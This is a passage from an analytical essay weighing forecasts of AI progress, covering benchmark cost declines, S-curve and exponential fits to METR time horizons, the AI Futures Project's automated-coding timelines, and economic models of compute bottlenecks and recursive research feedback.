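*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how the cost of a fixed benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest token prices available at the time. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks since 2023. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Pplware's press account of their September 2026 report, one score on science questions cost $0.30 per question with o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index for the whole market, much as statisticians do for computers. It estimated each model's capability from thousands of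 benchmark scores and measured how the list price per token changed at constant capability.

| Source | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed score on GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed score on AIME problems | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed score on SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) |
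| Emberson and Roodman, in Pplware | The cheapest route to a fixed score, five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| Zhu | A token at constant capability, January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4) |

Zhu's figure is the outlier, partly because Emberson and Roodman's calculation assumes that buyers switch to the cheapest suitable model whenever one appears, which real customers rarely do. Another reason is that a price per token misses any saving from shorter reasoning. Zhu also finds that the index fell in steps as new models arrived and did not fall between January and July 2026, although the interval for those months is wide. In the paper's November 2026 revision, Zhu withdrew an earlier result on the price per completed task. The token counts behind it came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the corrected intervals allow for either a rise or a fall.

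The fast price declines may also overstate technical progress. Developers can tune small models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch warns that such models tend to be more brittle on other tasks. Part of the fall may also come from lower profit margins rather than cheaper computing. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman found that the price of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years, which is still nearly fivefold a year. They suggest that a developer can charge extra until competitors catch up, though they did not test this.

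Although a given capability gets cheaper over time, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers kept reaching new records with bigger models and longer reasoning. The falling prices Epoch reports for a fixed capability can therefore be real even if Ord is right that the bill for the newest capability rises each year.

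A short calculation shows what happens when the two trends run together. Suppose the launch cost of record performance rises g-fold a year, and the cost of any given performance then falls f-fold a year. A buyer with a fixed budget has to wait for each record to become affordable, and the wait grows by ln g / ln f years for every year of progress at the frontier. What that buyer can afford advances at

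1 / (1 + ln g / ln f)

of the frontier's speed. The mildest pair of rates in the ranges that Gundlach and colleagues give (g = 3, f = 10) yields 68%, and the harshest (g = 18, f = 5) yields 36%. On these numbers rising costs slow affordable progress a good deal without stopping it. The delay would be shorter if budgets grew because longer tasks are worth more.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated progress at a fixed price. Among models that offered the best value when they were released, holding price constant cut the estimated rate of improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by less than a fifth on the AIME problems and SWE-bench Verified. The GPQA Diamond result is less certain than it looks, because the same adjustment made no difference among the seven models that set records on that test. How much of past progress came from higher spending seems to depend on the task, but the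 samples are too small to be sure.

### A slowdown forecast for 2027

In February 2026, Ord expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027, and perhaps a little in 2026. He thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched a normal pre-training run. A further tenfold increase would then be affordable, since OpenAI had already paid for a pre-training run about ten times larger than usual with GPT-4.5. A lot of new computing capacity was also about to arrive. He would not be surprised if METR's horizons kept lengthening in the meantime as developers spent more on inference, because a measure that ignores cost may not reveal the problem he describes.

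Progress in 2026 therefore fits his forecast as well as it fits steady growth. In September, the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising by 14 points a year, but developers were rapidly increasing their spending to achieve this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. By Ord's argument, progress should slow when developers can no longer afford such growth in spending, or when the same growth brings smaller gains.

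Epoch AI finds that models without extended reasoning have gained only 6 points a year on the same index. If RL and longer reasoning stopped adding anything, progress might fall towards that rate, though 6 may be too low an estimate because developers have probably put less effort into non-reasoning models lately. Ord didn't specify how large a slowdown would count as "appreciable". A drop from 14 points a year to 6 clearly would, but if the rate fell only to 11, both sides could claim to be right.

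## The view that progress will level off without new breakthroughs

If Ord is right, a large enough budget would keep progress going. People who expect progress to level off think each method has a limit that extra spending cannot raise, so progress continues only as long as researchers keep finding new methods. Some look for the limit in the data. Others infer it from how language models work, and don't think a fitted curve could confirm it or rule it out.

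### An S-curve through METR's horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the case from data. They took the 15 models that METR had counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their time horizons:

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^−(δ1·d + δ2))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set how steep the curve is and where it sits in time. In the fitted curve, the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, falls on 6 June 2025. METR had rejected S-curves because it saw no sign of slowing, but Ge and colleagues reply that METR's data contain such a sign.

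On this curve the percentage growth rate is δ1(1 − h/γ). It falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point, where h is half of γ. An inflection point in June 2025 therefore implies that horizons were by then taking twice as long to double as they had early on. METR's straight-line fits to the same tasks instead show doubling times getting shorter, from 196 days for the whole period to 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Part of that speed-up may come from the tasks, since in 2023 and 2024 the leading models crossed the range below 30 minutes, where Drew Nguyen and Fithian found gains unusually easy. Even so, an S-curve can match the fast growth of 2024 only by starting far too low in 2019, and the fitting method barely penalized that error.

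### Why the errors of fit are not a fair contest

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted and measured horizons. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Fitted to minimise | Parameters | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | Squared error in minutes | 3 | 27 | 5 minutes |
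| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm | 2 | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | Misfit to success and failure on tasks | 6 | 204 | 14 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible splines | Same | 14 | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | Same | 6 | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The simple S-curve has by far the smallest error, but Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error, while METR fitted its line to minimise a different one.

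Measuring error in squared minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 20% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, adds about a thousand times as much to the score as a 20% miss on the first GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. A single miss of 71 minutes would account for the exponential's whole score. Predicting a horizon of a millionth of a second for GPT-2, when METR measured about 2 seconds, would add almost nothing.

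The S-curve's extra parameter also gives it an advantage. With a distant enough ceiling, an S-curve is practically an exponential, so it could never fit noticeably worse under the same measure of error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they judged every curve on the data they had fitted it to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the April report in which Denain and Barry found acceleration, used a better test, comparing curves by how well they predicted data held back from the fit.

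### The ceiling against later models

A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so the date of that point is enough to estimate the ceiling. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. The fitted curve must have passed through about 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes, give or take 10% or 20%.

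| Model | METR's tasks | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original suite | 289 | 110–1,268 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | New suite | 320 | 170–729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New suite | 719 | about 300–3,960 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | New suite | about 960 | beyond reliable range |

The first row is the cleanest comparison because the tasks are the same. Opus 4.5 scored well above 200 minutes. METR had published that figure on 19 December 2025, nearly seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, but they did not include it. The figure alone would not have refuted them, since its interval extends down to 110 minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was also only 27 minutes, slightly less than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32, so there had been no advance at that level of reliability.

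The 2026 results are harder to reconcile with the curve. The new suite raised the horizons of recent models by 11% to 55%, and even a 55% increase would lift the ceiling only to about 310 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice that. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes a METR researcher who calls the measurement extremely noisy, so the model's true horizon could just possibly be near the adjusted ceiling. But GPT-5.2 had already reached six hours, about half the Opus 4.6 figure, two months earlier. Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, which also reports METR's warning about noise. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, more than seven times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Noise in METR's tasks could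 have inflated one of these readings, but it would have to be very large to bring all of them down to a plateau at 200 or even 310 minutes.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for forecasters who predict a slowdown too early, ahead of years of official forecasts that solar power was about to level off. The ranking is fair to the fitted curve but less fair to Ge and colleagues, who wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. Their own curve failed within months, which illustrates that fragility. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses a Bayesian comparison of four curve shapes and also finds that METR's data do little to distinguish between them.

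*Position*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer title, which states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past but mentions no newer measurements, which the claim needed by then.

### A second curve for reasoning

Ge and colleagues also fitted a model with two components, and this one deserves separate treatment:

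h(d) = γ1 · b(d) · (1 + γ2 · r(d))

The S-curve b represents the base model, meaning everything except reasoning, and the S-curve r represents reasoning, which counts only when a model has been trained to reason and does so. The γs set how much each component contributes. The two components are multiplied because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model more useful. In this account, scaling up data and model size drove growth until further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then took over. In the fit, the base curve bends on 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the reasoning curve bends on 6 June 2026.

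A theorem in the same paper explains why such a process might look exponential. Ge and colleagues multiply k equally steep S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Before the first inflection point, all k factors grow exponentially, so the product grows k times as fast as each factor alone. Each factor contributes little further growth once it passes its inflection point. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum. With three factors, the doubling time rises to about one and a half times its original length after the first inflection point and three times after the second, and then growth levels off. An observer with noisy data covering only part of the curve could easily mistake it for an exponential until the last factor levels off.

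The theorem does not fully fit the history. In a plain product of S-curves, the percentage growth rate can only fall, because every factor's growth rate falls from the beginning, yet horizons grew faster after 2024. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because it has a 1 in the brackets, so the bracket stays near 1 while reasoning is negligible and then climbs. But the theorem does not cover models with that added 1.

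The two bends are also hard to tell apart because every model in the data set released after November 2024 could reason at length, and METR measured only the combined result. Slower progress in base models with faster progress in reasoning would give much the same time horizons as the reverse. Epoch AI finds slower progress in models without extended reasoning, which gives the paper's account some outside support, though those models still gain 6 points a year on Epoch's index.

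The two-component model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Starting from o3's 94 minutes and doubling every 196 days gives seven and a half hours on that date. Neither component can more than double after its bend, so the plateau could be at most about four times as high, or 30 hours. It would probably be much lower, because the base curve had already been flattening for a year and a half. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were therefore ahead of the forecast, but neither reading exceeds the highest plateau the model allows, so the two-component model, unlike the simple S-curve, is consistent with their results.

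By this view's own test, a plateau should have started to show from July 2026. The early results are unfavourable, including the continued growth on checkable tasks in METR's November update. METR also found faster progress at Anthropic, based partly on a benchmark index of the company's models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The internal models that METR examined include some that finished training between July and October 2026, when the plateau should have been starting to show. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

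Public models give weaker evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, concedes that data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Growth could also slow without leveling off. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January measurements, put growth at about 10-fold a year and expected it to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute. Before 2024, horizons grew about 3-fold a year. A return to that rate would disappoint people who rely on the recent trend, but horizons would still grow 27-fold in three years.

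### Limits in the method itself

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, have argued for years that language models have limits that scale will not remove. LeCun mainly argues that a system trained to predict text learns about the world only through what people have written. Animals and small children learn how objects behave by watching and acting, and they can use that knowledge to predict the effects of an action before they try it. LeCun thinks a machine needs a comparable model of the world, learned from richer data than text. Marcus argues that neural networks work well on cases close to their training examples but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones, and that they should be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning to fix this.

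Curves fitted to past horizons cannot confirm or refute this view. LeCun and Marcus are making a claim about the limits of one kind of method, and the curves reflect whatever methods developers were using at the time.

LeCun also makes a more mathematical argument. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens stays right with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. The subtask account of time horizons uses the same formula, which sets a limit only if e stays fixed. On METR's new suite, the horizon rose from 121 minutes for o3 to 719 for Opus 4.6 in ten months. Under the subtask account, this means the rate of fatal errors per subtask fell to about a sixth of what it was. Models that check their own work can also recover from mistakes, in which case e counts only the mistakes they fail to correct.

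The best reply to Marcus comes from results in mathematics. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that AI helped to settle a problem that had been open for 87 years. Nobody had written down a solution for a model to imitate, so the result counts against the view that these systems only rearrange familiar material, though "helped" leaves open how much the mathematicians did. Marcus could answer that systems which run code or check proofs already contain the symbolic machinery he asked for, and LeCun could answer that reinforcement learning goes well beyond predicting text. Both replies are reasonable, but they concede that developers can add what was missing without abandoning language models.

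A narrower limit looks more plausible on the 2026 evidence. Reinforcement learning needs a score and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a direction for research. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If the limit comes from the lack of a reliable score, capability could level off in work that depends on judgment and keep rising in programming and mathematics.

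### When breakthroughs keep arriving

The airspeed record is a non-AI example of stacked S-curves. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes three or four generations of engine that each improved quickly, approached a limit and gave way to a better one, so the record kept rising for decades. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

If AI works like this, people who expect steady growth and people who expect levelling off can agree on the past trend but disagree about how often new components will arrive. If, for illustration, each new component eventually multiplied the time horizon by 100, one every 3.8 years would sustain METR's original growth rate of 3.4-fold a year. Sustaining the 17-fold rate since 2024 would require one every 1.6 years. Reasoning arrived in September 2024, so on that schedule its successor was due by about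 spring 2026.

The essay suggests that someone who knows nothing about a trend's causes should expect it to last, on average, about as long again as it already has. It counts from 2019 and gets a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. This estimate depends heavily on the starting date, since the same formula gives about 46% when counting from the speed-up of early 2024.

A long enough period without a new component would distinguish the two views. If developers spent three years scaling up their models, reinforcement learning and inference, but introduced no new kind of training, the steady-growth view predicts that doublings would continue at the usual pace, while the levelling-off view predicts that they would slow until something new arrived. In one small version of this experiment, Khatri and colleagues held an RL recipe fixed and saw its gains flatten. This supports the idea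 that single components level off, although a better recipe then raised the ceiling.

The test works only if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as a new component. Otherwise any year of good progress could be credited to a breakthrough identified afterwards. This problem already arises with the speed-up at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours, METR thinks a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. Someone who believes in stacked curves could answer that a component's steep phase may well last a year, or could count AI's own help with research as the new component.

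## The view that progress will speed up

AI's help with research, if it counts as a new component, differs from the earlier ones because better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. This feedback is the main reason people give for expecting acceleration. Some also expect time horizons to double more and more quickly even without it, because each doubling may require fewer new skills than the last. Either effect would bend METR's trend upwards, so the bend alone would not be enough to identify the cause.

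The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, includes both effects in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The trend can bend downwards if compute and staff grow more slowly, and upwards if AI speeds up research or doublings get easier.

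### Easier doublings

The parameter d sets how the increase in effective compute needed to double the time horizon changes from one doubling to the next. If one doubling takes a 3-fold increase and d is 0.9, the next takes a 3^0.9-fold increase, or about 2.7-fold. At d = 1, every doubling takes the same increase, so steady growth in effective compute gives METR's exponential. The horizon grows more slowly than that if d is above 1 and superexponentially if d is below 1, meaning the doubling time shrinks.

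Suppose effective compute grows steadily and the next doubling takes T months. All future doublings together then take

T(1 + d + d² + …) = T / (1 − d)

months, which is a finite time whenever d is below 1. With T = 4 and d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. In the same 40 months, d = 1 gives ten doublings and d = 1.1 gives about seven. Small differences in d can therefore move the group's forecasts by years.

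Kokotajlo argues for a value below 1 by considering an AI that can reliably complete projects that take a professional ten years. He finds it hard to believe that such an AI would need four more doublings to manage a 160-year project, since the ten-year project presumably already requires most of the same planning and error correction. The group also argues more formally that if developers eventually build AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length, the horizon must at some point reach infinity, which exponential growth never does.

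One answer is that "eventually" gives no date, so d could stay at 1 for the next ten doublings and the horizon could then jump. The group accepts that a sudden jump is possible, but says forecasters who don't know when it will come should let its probability rise smoothly over time.

The formal argument also depends on how "horizon" is defined. The AI Futures Project takes a horizon of X to mean that an employer would do better to hire a person for tasks much longer than X. METR defines it by the AI's success rate. An AI could beat every human team at ten-year projects and still fail at more than half of them, so its horizon would be finite by METR's definition. In the subtask account, the horizon becomes infinite only if the rate of uncorrected failures falls to zero.

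Critics have also pointed out that METR's plain exponential held up well for most of a year after publication, while progress fell behind the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from April 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 has since far exceeded the original exponential, which weakens the first point. But a faster exponential fits that result as well as a superexponential does.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo himself was reluctant to read the speed-up since 2024 as a sign that d is below 1, because other benchmarks had sped up at the same time and nobody expects superexponential growth on those. He thought the likelier cause was the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which companies could not sustain once it made up most of their training compute. He still considered it plausible, though not likely, that the speed-up was the start of the rise to infinity. He also worried that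 METR would stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost much more to build and time, and that forecasters might then be unable to tell such a rise from a steady exponential.

### Twenty-one months to automated coding

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred a different yardstick, partly because people disagreed so strongly about d. The new yardstick is the coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes software engineers at an AI company faster. If u is the speed-up today, U the speed-up at which AI fully automates coding, and τ the time in which u − 1 doubles, then full automation is

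τ × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

away. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20x at full automation. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That points to the spring of 2028, on the group's condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The formula subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1x means no help at all. There is also a less obvious reason to use u − 1. If AI does a share a of the coding instantly and people do the rest, the speed-up u is 1/(1 − a), so u − 1 equals a/(1 − a). If that ratio grows exponentially, the automated share follows an S-curve from 0 to 100%. A speed-up of 2x means AI does half the work, and 20x means it does 95%. The steady exponential in the forecast therefore amounts to assuming that automation follows a smooth S-curve, with no tasks left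 over that only people can do.

The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time, using other values that he or his colleagues discuss.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months to full automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 |
| Speed-up today is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 |
| Speed-up today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
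| Doubling time is about 2 months | 4.2 | 8 |
| Full automation needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 |

Estimates of the current speed-up conflict. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thinks these figures are too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026, the average answer was 4x. Surveys probably overstate the speed-up, since an earlier METR study found that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Kokotajlo's figure of 2x is a judgment between these estimates. It also draws on a private estimate of 1.7x from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covers all AI research labour.

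The doubling time matters most because the forecast is proportional to it, but the evidence for it is very thin. In seven months, the average answer in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x. The excess over 1x therefore grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview had arrived ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and then to 5 months out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. He argues that employees' exaggeration matters only if it has been increasing. It may have been, for example if engineers now count work they would never have attempted without AI. The calculation is also sensitive to its small starting value. If the first average had been 1.5x, the doubling time before Kokotajlo's adjustments would have been 2.7 months.

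No direct evidence supports the 20x threshold, because nobody has yet seen an AI that replaces a coding staff. The full model by Kokotajlo and his colleagues gives 32x. They lowered this to 20x because an AI might be able to do all the coding but do some of it less efficiently than people. An error here would have little effect on the forecast, since even 32x adds only four months.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when forecasts based on time horizons and on company revenue gave nearly the same date. However, he had guessed inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

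Usage data cannot show how much AI speeds up research. The programmer Simon Willison describes an OpenAI chart of what its median researcher spends on AI each day, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the latest jump came when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra. Researchers evidently find the tools worth using heavily, but the chart measures only their spending.

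### From faster coding to faster progress

Making coding 20 times faster would make AI progress less than 20 times faster. Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and the skill to choose experiments and interpret the results, which the AI Futures Project calls research taste. In the group's model, better coding matters less and less after coding is fully automated, because an AI company runs short of compute for experiments.

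The group found out how much these details matter when it corrected its own work. In the model behind *AI 2027*, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software permanently improved at twice the rate. But ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. When the group accounted for this and expected less help from AI before full automation, its median forecast for a superhuman coder became about two years later. Including experiment compute added another year.

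AI could greatly speed up software progress without making it keep accelerating. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that AI able to automate AI research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Forethought puts the chance that progress would then accelerate further at about 60%. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project modelled a narrower case in which coding and compute stay fixed and only research taste improves. In its median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last, but doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations.

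Progress can keep accelerating only if each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round requires. Optimists argue that AI labour can grow far faster than the human workforce ever did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, so research effort would surge once the two were of similar size. But research may be limited by something that AI labour cannot supply.

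### Can labour replace compute?

The main objection to runaway progress is that ideas need testing, and a million automated researchers who share the same chips can propose more experiments but cannot run more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges policy-makers to prepare for an intelligence explosion, but also lists limits on compute and data among the things that may slow it.

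Economists express the disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. A standard formula for research effort F, with compute K and labour L, is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

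and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and labour then grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 (each unit of labour needs its own unit of compute) | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | 35-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, the two are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double that effort. Above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and effort can grow without limit even if compute stays fixed.

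To find out which applies, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They checked how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

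They then changed one of the inputs to the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run. This is the relevant input if ideas need testing near the scale of the largest models. With the same data, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra labour would be nearly useless without more experiments.

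Both answers come from the same fact, that wages made up a shrinking share of the companies' research spending. The price of a unit of compute fell sharply over the decade, so if raw compute is the input, companies shifted their spending towards something that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If experiments are the input, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

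The data give some reason to doubt the optimistic version. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The result of 2.58 is also fragile, falling to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that determines whether effort has a ceiling (though with a standard error of 0.10, the true value could be just above 1).

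The pessimistic version relies even more on an assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by construction, and once the analysis controls for training compute, only headcount is left to explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, cites a very different estimate for the same year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute and final training runs only 10%. If the true ratio stayed constant over the decade, using the wrong value would not affect the elasticities, but if it changed, both could be wrong.

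The history of scaling laws offers evidence both for and against relying on small experiments. Kaplan's team drew wrong conclusions about large models from small ones, but Hoffmann's team used small models to find a rule that held up at a larger scale. Small experiments can settle important questions, but researchers may not know which results will carry over until someone pays for a large run. AI researchers might get better at predicting which results will carry over, and Lifland expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute.

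The compute objection is much stronger against an explosion on fixed hardware than against acceleration in general, because companies keep adding hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop in which better AI brings in more revenue to buy more chips. This loop can relieve the bottleneck, though they expect it to work more slowly than software improvements.

### Measuring the feedback

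Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a formula for research. They ask instead how strongly progress already made raises the rate of further progress. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given capability takes half as much training compute. With staff and compute fixed, progress accelerates if

s + r × c > 1

Without extra help from AI, a 1% rise in A changes the rate of new improvements by s%. The same rise also increases AI's capability by c%, and each 1% increase in capability raises the rate of new improvements by r%. Growth speeds up only if s + cr exceeds 1, because the growth rate of A is the rate of new improvements divided by A. If A rises by 1% and the rate of new improvements rises by only 0.8%, growth slows down. In most industries s is well below 1, so growth can speed up only if AI contributes a lot.

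In their rough calibration, the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a 15% gain per point would multiply research productivity about 7-fold in a year, while a 9% gain would multiply it 3.3-fold. By this estimate, the feedback is substantial but too weak to sustain itself, although they think it has been getting stronger.

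The 9% comes from speed-ups that AI engineers reported, so it has the same weaknesses as the surveys behind Kokotajlo's numbers. If engineers exaggerate, the true figure is even further below the threshold. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose". They thought that no possible bottleneck had overwhelming evidence behind it and that nobody could rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

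Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the feedback into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving capability alone leaves a fixed supply of AI labour to cover more and more tasks.

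Tadepalli measures efficiency and capability each by its return, the number of doublings that past progress produced for each doubling of research input. A return above 1 is high enough for progress to speed up. He estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, a return of 1.07. The return for capability depends on how much research work a longer time horizon automates. He assumes that research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as METR's test tasks, so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do, which gives a return of 3.45.

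Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it only reflects how he spread his inputs over the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and estimates of its past growth range from about 9% to 3.2-fold a year. The capability figure may be less secure than it looks, because METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, and they may not represent researchers' daily work.

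Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, the main subject of the dispute over substitution, and including it could change the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in AI chips of about 3.3-fold a year. If experiment compute had grown at that rate and made up half of research input, total input would have grown about 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the return on efficiency would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9. The central estimate is so close to 1 that even a modest change in what counts as research input can move it below 1.

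### Signs of acceleration inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI and that this speeds up its work, though AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress, while METR's October assessment found that the pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. These findings differ less than they seem to, because when the best estimate is close to a doubling, the choice of measure and period can determine whether a company reports one.

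Neither finding isolates AI's contribution, since the suspected research breakthrough and Anthropic's fast-growing compute could also have raised the pace. Showing that the feedback sustains itself would require the pace to keep rising without such growth in other inputs.

A temporary speedup could also look like the start of a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster on a chip. Suppose a training run has two stages that each make up half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that stage free, the run would still cost half as much as before. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stop until AI could improve the other stage.

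The feedback depends on how much AI helps with the work researchers actually do, so the slow growth that Naam sees in the length of real tasks at OpenAI also casts doubt on the size of the effect. If he is right, part of the gain on test tasks is not reaching the research. But his data cover only four months at one company, and a researcher could also gain a lot by handing over many more tasks of the same length. The companies could help settle this by publishing two of the figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask for, the share of technical advances that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms are improving inside the companies.

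## Can the data fix the shape and ceiling of the curve?
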